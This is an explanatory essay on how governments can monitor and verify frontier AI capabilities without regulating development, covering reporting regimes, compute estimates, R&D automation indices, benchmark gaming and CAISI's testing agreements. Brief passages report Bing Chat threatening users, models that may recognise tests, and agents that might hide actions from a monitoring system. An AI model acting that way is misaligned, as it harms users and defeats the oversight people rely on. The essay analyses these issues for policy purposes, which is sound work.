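# Monitoring and Verifying AI Capabilities Without Regulating Development

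## What capability monitoring is and how it differs from regulating development

Capability monitoring means finding out, repeatedly and reliably, what artificial intelligence systems can do and how fast that is changing. A monitor may run tests on a model, collect reports from the company that trained it, or track the computing power that goes into new systems. None of these activities determines whether or how the company may build a model, whereas direct regulation of development does so through rules backed by permits, bans or penalties.

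American politics currently mixes monitoring with regulation. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress has many proposals but no consensus. Some, such as mandatory incident reports, would give officials information, while others, such as federal safety standards, would bind developers.

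### The basic terms

A capability is something a system can do when competent people try to get it to, which may differ from what it usually does. A chatbot that refuses to write a computer virus may still write one if a user rewords the request or trains the model a little further. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophical paper, proposes that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". One lucky success in a hundred attempts is therefore not enough. A failure counts against the capability only if the model made a proper attempt, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test was poor.

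Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty. The information need not be exact, so a test that narrows the estimate of a model's success rate from 0–100% to 30–50% is a measurement. They use "monitoring" to mean measurement repeated over time so that policymakers can notice changes. Verification means checking a claim about a system against evidence that the claimant does not control, and forecasting means estimating future capabilities from the record so far.

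Suppose a developer reports that its best model solved 40 of 100 fixed programming tasks in March, 55 in June and 70 in September. Each score is a measurement, and tracking the scores over time is monitoring. An outside tester who runs the September model on the same tasks and gets 69 has partly verified the developer's score. Predicting that the December model will solve about 85 is forecasting, which requires the further assumption that scores will keep rising by 15 tasks a quarter. The series can also mislead even if every score is accurate. If the September model was given better tools than the June model, the tools account for part of the rise.

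### How developers make a frontier model, and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer first chooses a design, training data and a computing budget. Training then runs for weeks or months on a very large number of chips, adjusting the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. The developer tests the model, often uses it internally, and then releases it. The release is commonly through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model without giving them its weights.

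Before training, there is no model to test, but the plan states the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations the run will use), which roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Checkpoints saved during training provide early test results to anyone allowed to see them. Once training ends, the finished model can be tested fully. When the developer uses the model internally, it can record what the model does on real work, but outsiders see little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited external oversight. The public can test the model only once it is released and available for anyone to use.

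The expense of training makes monitoring easier, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models and a monitor only has to watch those few. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, puts the largest training investment of 2017 at $600,000 and the cost of the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its first full statement in 2021. They began with the problem that companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and that governments tend to learn about a technology once it is already in use. Governments learned about facial recognition and deepfakes this way, although researchers had worked publicly on the underlying techniques for years. Officials who wanted to know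 more would convene experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and slow. They wanted something closer to the figures on inflation or road traffic that governments already use in other policy areas.

Whittlestone and Clark cite two studies of facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards institute, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Each study tested systems at a single point in time, but companies update their products constantly, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test them continuously. For capabilities still in the laboratory, they proposed tracking publications, benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of tasks), datasets and compute.

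The uses Whittlestone and Clark list for monitoring include directing research funds, comparing countries, publishing rankings of products and giving early warning. Later writers developed early warning the furthest. Language models trained with more compute tend to have more potential for benefit and harm, so a government that tracks where large amounts of compute go can learn which companies are about to have highly capable systems. Monitoring can also check compliance, since a regulator has to retest a frequently updated system to know whether it still meets a rule. Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to speed up regulation and also to allow earlier, lighter-touch interventions. They worried that a measurement body would produce figures no policymaker had asked for, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a known policy need.

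They closed with three predictions of what would follow if governments did not adopt such a scheme:

- Private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology whose costs fall on others.
- The information gap would widen until some deployment surprised policymakers into hurried and ill-informed lawmaking.
- Others, most likely companies, would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

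Governments did act, so there was no clean test of the predictions. The prediction about surprise has held up best. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, call the policymaking that followed the launch of ChatGPT hasty and panicked. They add that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute and design details, details of a kind that laboratories had until recently published with their large models. The evidence for the prediction about exploitation is weaker. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in early 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on the causes. The episode did no serious harm, but the lessons stayed inside the company. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) found that most of regulators' information about AI models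 came from nongovernmental actors. This fits the prediction about commercial measurement schemes, but the paper also judged the information valuable.

### From a customer's access to a developer's records

Whittlestone and Clark specified in a footnote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. Elsewhere they allowed an exception for security matters, where industry and government might share confidential information about emerging threats. The limit would have denied governments little information in 2021, when so much of the field's data was public.

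Both authors soon went beyond it. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that leading laboratories voluntarily send the British government a "training run report" before training, during it, and before and after release. If possible, the government would get a month's notice before training and another month's before release. The report would list every evaluation and its result, the compute used, and the number, type and location of the chips. The laboratories had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access could not replace the reports, because developers run some tests that officials lack the skill to run and because questioning a model cannot reveal certain facts about how it was developed. A report can also arrive before the model is finished. Clark, in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, wanted the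 government to be able to prompt any frontier model, to check companies' claims and to look for dangerous uses before release. He thought an API would be enough for about 90% of this work.

The demands have since grown. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because without it a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control over AI using open sources, treats access to semi-open and closed data as the primary constraint. A monitor with only a customer's access can't examine a model until it is released. If a developer uses each model internally for four months first, the monitor is always measuring the frontier as it was four months earlier, and it never sees a model the developer keeps to itself.

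### Three questions that separate monitoring from direct regulation

Monitoring capabilities and regulating development may involve the same tests on the same models, but they can be distinguished by what the developer must supply, what happens after a bad finding, and who must prove what before work may continue.

Capability monitoring requires developers to provide information, whereas direct regulation requires them to act in particular ways. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction in food law between requiring nutrition labels and banning ingredients. They call the first kind of rule "process" regulation, because it limits how developers work, and the second "substantive", because it limits what developers can do with their systems. Their "process" category could in principle include rules on how systems are built, which monitoring excludes, but most of the 15 measures they propose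 are documentation requirements. For example, a developer would have to document whether it has shutdown procedures and what they are, but could comply by stating that it has none. A rule that every developer must have such a procedure would regulate conduct.

Under monitoring, a bad finding informs officials, who can then warn the people at risk, revise a forecast, or ask the legislature for new powers. Under direct regulation, the finding has a direct legal effect, such as a fine or a refused licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats "regulatory visibility" (disclosure, audits, and protection for whistleblowers) as a separate building block from the enforcement of safety standards. Regulators can enforce those standards through penalties after a violation or by requiring licences in advance. The paper considers licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches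 look inadequate.

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to sellers in stages. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a strep drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that drugs worked.

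Current AI proposals fall along a scale according to who bears the burden of proof. Under pure monitoring, a developer proves nothing in advance and only has to answer truthfully. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill drafted by Anthropic that combines reports and outside evaluators with a power to halt a model, but the government would have to persuade a federal judge to use that power. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work by emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports a framework that puts the burden on developers, who would have to demonstrate that high-risk systems are safe and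 win federal approval before release.

How much a government needs to know before it acts also depends on the kind of rule it is considering. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt rules that produce information, since such rules are meant to improve that understanding. They give the example of a compute threshold above which developers must register a model. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, so the threshold will catch some harmless models, whose developers will have to complete unnecessary paperwork. If the same threshold triggered a ban, it would block those harmless models, a much more serious mistake.

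### One model under two regimes

Suppose a model, M, is large enough to fall under either a monitoring regime or a licensing regime. The monitoring regime is a compulsory version of Mulani and Whittlestone's reporting scheme. The licensing regime is the one in *Certified Safe*, which copies how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

| Stage | Monitoring | Licensing |
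|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer reports the planned compute, chips and location a month ahead, then starts. | The developer applies for authorisation, with a timeline, estimates of how capability will progress and verification of agreed security measures. It waits for the answer. |
| During training | The developer reports test results from checkpoints. | The regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. |
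| After training | The developer reports all its tests a month before release, and officials may try the model. | The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list. |
| Release | The developer decides. | The regulator states the conditions of use and the continuing duties, or M stays unreleased. |

Suppose that halfway through training, M solves 30 of 50 cyberattack tasks, when the developer had expected 15. Under monitoring, officials learn this from the next report and can tell banks and hospitals to fix security flaws sooner, while training continues. Under licensing, the regulator can add a requirement that M's safeguards block 99 of every 100 harmful requests. When training ends, the safeguards block 96. Officials under both systems know this figure, but the monitored developer may release M once its month's notice is up, while the licensed developer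 must wait until the safeguards meet the requirement.

If those four requests in a hundred could do great damage, licensing has clearly done better. But licensing works only as well as its list of requirements. *Certified Safe* itself counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments for each requirement among its major challenges. *The Closing Window* observes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so a score is a poor guide to the level of risk. A weak test does less damage under monitoring, where a false alarm makes officials somewhat less credible, than under licensing, where it can delay a harmless model for months.

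Licensing also depends on monitoring. The first challenge *Certified Safe* names is unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company. A developer that has trained a model can use it for its own research without releasing it, and a regulator who cannot see inside the company will not know about the violation.

### When the report is compulsory

The compulsory report on M is harder to classify, because the law requires it and a developer that fails to file could face a fine. It still counts as monitoring, since the law requires disclosure without restricting how the developer builds the model. Similarly, the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to disclose specified financial information quarterly and annually, and a company that reports poor results has still complied. A duty can reasonably be classed as monitoring if the developer could meet it in full without altering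 the model, as M's developer could at every stage.

Timing slightly blurs the distinction between monitoring and regulating development. If the month's notice before training is compulsory, it becomes a waiting period, though officials cannot use it to refuse permission. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) leaves open at which stages reports should be due, and whether the timing should differ between governments and other recipients. In his essay, Clark imagines a case closer to regulation, in which a government agrees to a release only if its own experts can first evaluate the model for a particular misuse. The company meets this condition by giving the experts access, whatever they find. If permission also depended on the result, the arrangement would be a licence.

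A more serious objection is that disclosure duties change how developers build even when no rule tells them to. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) warns that overbroad duties can have a chilling effect on AI companies and force them to disclose information they have good reason to keep secret. Mulani and Whittlestone raise the possibility that a developer that must report its test results has a reason not to run the tests. Casper and colleagues show that this incentive already exists. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day read the document to a jury.

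The two groups propose different remedies. Mulani and Whittlestone would give developers assurances about how the government may use the information, perhaps including protection from liability. Casper and colleagues would make risk assessments compulsory and let courts compare one developer's documents with those of its peers. Assurances leave developers freer but weaken the deterrent somewhat. Compulsory assessment makes it harder for developers to remain ignorant of risks, but it requires them to carry out a specific activity, though it still doesn't dictate how they design their systems.

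Casper and colleagues are counting on disclosure to change behaviour. They expect outside scrutiny to make developers compete to improve their safety practices, much as Whittlestone and Clark hoped that public rankings would discourage harmful products. They argue that disclosure is far less burdensome than substantive rules, and that the largest developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding items on the list. Critics also fear that reports will eventually lead to prohibitions. Casper and colleagues reply that this could happen only if decision-makers found the reports persuasive, and that a democratic society has little need to be protected from information about what it consumes.

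This is convincing about legal freedom. A developer that dislikes its own results may add safeguards, or it may report the results and release the model anyway. A prohibition would remove the second choice. It is less convincing about pressure, because if courts may compare developers' documents, the most careful company's practice can become a standard that no legislature adopted but that other developers would be unwise to ignore. Requiring only a short list of facts, each tied to a question that officials need answered, limits that pressure and reduces what could leak if the government fails to guard the reports.

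## Choosing what to measure

A short list of indicators has to start from the harms officials fear, because most of what a monitor could count about an AI company is unrelated to those harms. To get from a harm to an indicator, the monitor names the harm, works out what capabilities an AI system would need to cause it, finds a test or outward sign of those capabilities, and sets a warning level some way below the level at which the danger begins.

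### Autonomous cyberattack as an example

"AI makes hacking worse" is too vague to measure. A more specific harm is an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers with no skilled person directing it. The system would have to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, spread to the critical machines and disable them, recovering from its own mistakes as it went. Writing malicious code on request is a different capability, and a high score for it would be weak evidence that a model could cause this harm. A better test is to have the model attempt the whole attack many times on a copy of a hospital network that is cut off from the internet, using the share of attempts that succeed as the indicator.

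Suppose security specialists judge that the danger begins at a success rate of 60%, and hospitals need six months to fix their networks after a warning. If the monitor tests every three months and the rate climbs by 3 points a month, it can rise by 27 points between the last test below the warning level and the end of the repairs. With another 8 points allowed for error in the test, the warning level has to be 60 − 27 − 8 = 25% for the repairs to finish in time. If the rate climbed by 6 points a month, the same calculation would give −2%, so no warning level on this test would leave enough time. The monitor would have to test more often or measure something that rises earlier, such as the share of attempts that reach the administrator's account.

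A model can cross a warning level while the danger is still low. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's account of those risks in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If two well-informed parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning level, officials will have trouble acting promptly on the warning.

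### Inputs, test results and use

Indicators fall into three groups. Inputs are what goes into making a model, mainly training compute, chips and spending. Test results are scores on set tasks. Indicators of use describe what happens when people use models, and include adoption figures, usage logs, incidents and the share of AI research that AI does.

| Family | How early it warns | How closely it tracks capability | Whether it needs the developer's help |
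|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Months before the model exists | Loosely | Partly. Outsiders can estimate chips and electricity, but usually not which run used them. |
| Test results | From the first checkpoint, for anyone with access | Closely, if the test is good | Yes before release, mostly no afterwards |
| Use | Once the model is at work, inside the company or outside | It shows the least a model can do, never the most | No for public incidents and billing data, yes for logs and internal work |

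In the hospital example, inputs indicate which developers may soon have a model worth testing, and the simulated attack measures the capability. Incidents reveal whether the test missed something, but only after someone has been harmed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026. One such incident shows that a system can carry out an attack under real conditions. A year without incidents is only weak evidence that systems lack the capability, since perhaps nobody tried to use it.

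A monitor with a small budget can use inputs as a cheap filter and test only the models that pass. Tests need constant replacement, which adds to their cost. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that within months, models reach the top of tests meant to challenge them for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

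### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the input with the most precise definition, and a monitor can estimate it from the model or from the hardware. Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (the individual weights), trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when training works out how to correct the weights. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

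6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the unit of training compute.

The hardware estimate starts from the chips. Suppose the developer used 10,000 of them for 60 days, and that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they achieve 35% of the peak. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds:

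10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimates are most useful together, because the first depends on what the developer reports and the second on facts that others may know, such as chip deliveries and electricity use. If the chips had in fact run for 120 days, the hardware estimate would be 3.6 × 10²⁵, twice what the reported model needs. The developer may have restarted a failed run, used half the time for experiments, trained the model further after the main run, or understated the model's size. The monitor can't tell which from the arithmetic, but it can ask the developer about each possibility.

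The estimate by model size can also be too high if it counts all of a model's parameters, because many large models use only some of them for any one token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total and used 200 billion at a time, the correct estimate would still be 1.8 × 10²⁵. Using the total would give 9 × 10²⁵, which is five times too high.

The two thresholds that matter in current law are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the Californian and New York statutes. The hypothetical run is over the first and at 18% of the second, which the same chips would need about eleven months to reach. Rough inputs are good enough here because the estimate stays between 1.3 and 2.3 × 10²⁵, above the first threshold and below the second, at any utilisation from 25% to 45%. For a run near a threshold, uncertainty about utilisation alone could make it unclear whether the run had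 crossed it.

### Why compute misleads

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months. A developer that needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in January could train an equally capable one in September with 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models.

Training compute can also understate the ability of a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The small model inherits part of the larger one's ability, but its own training run may be tiny, and the figure for that run leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Many current models also work through a problem at length before they answer, so the same model can solve harder problems when a customer pays for more computing at the time of use, even though its training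 compute hasn't changed.

Ranking models by training compute can give the wrong order, even for successive models from one company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. According to Epoch, OpenAI had gained more from further training on a smaller model than from a larger main training run.

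METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributes most of the change to AI itself. A monitor who watched only compute would have seen a steady trend while the rate of progress nearly doubled.

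### How much AI research AI does

The automation of AI research is worth tracking separately. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, every other indicator moves faster and each warning level leaves less time to respond, as the −2% in the hospital example showed. Outsiders can see little of this automation, so the figures come mainly from developers.

Anthropic published the most detailed measure of R&D automation in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the levels that matter most at present. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's model,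 led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

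The index is a self-rating, since the company chose the tasks and its own product, Claude, graded them. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement, and at least 64% of the work is rated just below it. If a new version of the grader moved a tenth of those tasks up a level, the headline figure would rise by more than six points with no change in how anyone worked. A monitor could guard against this by having people grade a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by keeping the same grader from one period to the next. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for small grading errors to explain, but the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of change.

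The share of tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, people could not review it fast enough and review became the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The tasks that remain may also be the ones that matter most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags far behind in choosing which goals to pursue.

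Asking the staff is the easiest way to measure speed, and probably the least reliable. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because respondents gave them little thought and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into the same gain for the company. In an earlier review, METR (2026) objected to an Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions among other problems.

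METR's own figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from benchmark scores. It measures how fast the models improve, which is closer to what a monitor wants to know than how busy they are. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 was lower because it left out the newest unreleased models. A monitor limited to released models would have made the same underestimate. Outsiders cannot fully check the higher figure, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

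Anthropic's index would be more useful if other companies used the same task list. Epoch AI has proposed a shared list modelled on O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Developers could sort their internal usage logs into categories such as writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. If AI led most of the coding at two companies but most of the decisions about what to run next at only one, a monitor would know to watch that company more closely.

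### Monitoring after release

Testers choose the conditions of pre-release tests. After release, customers connect the model to tools and put it to uses that the testers did not consider. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) divide the information available after release into three kinds: which products and industries have adopted a model, how people use those products, and what harm or near-harm results. They want governments to link the three, much as the FDA combines doctors' reports on individual patients with data on a drug's effects across the population.

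In the cyber example, a report that an AI agent broke into a clinic is only an anecdote until an investigator connects it to the logs. The monitor can then learn which model the agent used, which tools it had and how much a person helped. If the model did the whole job alone after passing its pre-release tests, the tests were wrong. Stein and colleagues suggest figures that governments could request routinely, including usage by industry and how much products let a model use tools such as a web browser. The second figure would be a rough guide to how far models can operate on their own.

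Some measurements need no cooperation from the developer. Willison (2026) describes an index that uses the card payments of 70,000 companies to estimate which models they buy, though it reacts slowly to new capability. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and the model made up 3.5% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models that month, against 28% for the older Opus 4.8. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code that AI agents have contributed to public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and finds 136.1 million contributions that it can attribute to a particular agent. It covers only public work and counts different units for different agents, so companies' totals are not directly comparable.

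Revenue can mislead too, because the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even when none of them is growing faster than before. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 to date. But Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. If one company earns $90 million and triples every year, and another earns $10 million and grows 10-fold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

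Developers have the best data, and can study it without exposing individual customers. Anthropic published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. Its Economic Index report, which also draws on usage data, found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which matches the results of formal tests and is a useful check on them. Developers also monitor their own agents. Raj reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The block rate is hard to interpret on its own because it would fall if the agents behaved better or if they got better at hiding what they were doing.

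*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites a March 2026 NIST report, which found that evaluation before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring afterwards lacked established methods and even a common vocabulary. Monitoring has lagged partly because no single company holds all the information. The developer may not know what a customer's product does, the customer may not know how the model works, and the person harmed may not know that AI was involved. Users also expect privacy, and companies regard adoption figures as commercially sensitive. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can run them on their own machines, where nobody collects the logs.

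### Once an indicator matters

Any indicator changes once the people it measures have a reason to care about it. Gasser and colleagues call this the measurement trap and trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy in 1975. Their best-known example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. In AI, benchmark questions have leaked into training data, so some rising scores reflect familiarity with the questions. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that questions from several standard tests had accidentally ended up in the model's training data.

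Gasser and colleagues think gaming the test is a worse problem for AI than for schools or car makers, because benchmarks feed directly into training and no human needs to work out how to do it. Their claim that models learn from a test while taking it goes too far, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test and lasting adaptation has to wait until the developer trains it again. A monitor can therefore block the most direct route to gaming by keeping its questions secret and replacing them often, but developers can still train for the general type of question, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

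Developers are about to face pressure to understate how much of their AI research is automated. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research above which companies would have incentives to move resources to other work. At present, a high automation figure can help a developer look advanced. If 40% automation triggered a slowdown, the developer would prefer to report 39%, and might get there by having an employee approve steps that Claude had already completed.

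A monitor can make gaming harder by pairing indicators that a developer can't easily distort together. For example, a company that keeps a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, still has to explain why its model scores as well as models trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Gasser and colleagues similarly recommend using several measures instead of one combined score, and several evaluators with different incentives. Developers have some reason to shade a figure that only informs officials, especially if it appears in public rankings, but much less than if the figure can stop a release.

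They also want evaluators to check regularly whether an indicator still measures what it was meant to measure. One warning sign is that the leading systems' scores bunch together. Stanford HAI gives an example from March 2026, when the leading models of four companies were within 25 points of one another in ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The top model, at 1,503, would win about 53% of votes against the fourth, at 1,481. The ratings alone don't show whether the models really were that close or the voters' questions no longer revealed the differences between them.

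One proposal would give every major evaluation an expiry date. This would make monitoring harder, because monitoring depends on repeating the same measurement. If a hospital test expires in June and a harder one replaces it in July, a fall in scores from 40% to 15% could reflect only the change of test. Running both tests on the same few models before dropping the old one would let the monitor convert between the two scales and compare results from before and after the change.

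## Choosing the legal basis: agreements, reporting duties and audits

Developers hold most of the information a monitor wants, so the monitor needs some legal basis for getting it. It can rely on what is public or persuade developers to accept tests. Legislators can also require developers to report, require them to hire outside auditors, or give officials the power to demand access and restrict a model. Each option compels more than the one before, but more compulsion doesn't always bring more information. By May 2026, an American testing centre with no legal powers was examining unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which California's AI safety statute gives state officials no right to do.

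### Public observation

A monitor can test a publicly available model without anyone's consent. It can start on the day of release and publish whatever it finds, and the developer can prevent this testing only by not releasing the model. If the weights can be downloaded, testers can also run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has examined publicly available Chinese models. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd credits CAISI with publishing research on serious security flaws in DeepSeek's open models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which CAISI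 and its British counterpart found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Without some further arrangement, officials could know more about a Chinese model that anyone can download than about an American one still in internal use.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

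According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

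The agreements seek information from developers but do not regulate their conduct. NIST hopes that they will lead to "voluntary product improvements", but a developer may release a model unchanged after reading CAISI's findings. It may also decline to sign, or stop cooperating, without breaking any law. The public has no right to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier company.

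### CAISI's budget, publications and leadership

CAISI is much smaller than the UK AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years, and British funding at almost six times that sum. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

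Administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department had already removed the description of the May agreements from its website without explanation. Some findings still came out, including the Kimi K3 evaluation, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) complains that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November, AP still described CAISI as no longer publishing its research.

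CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

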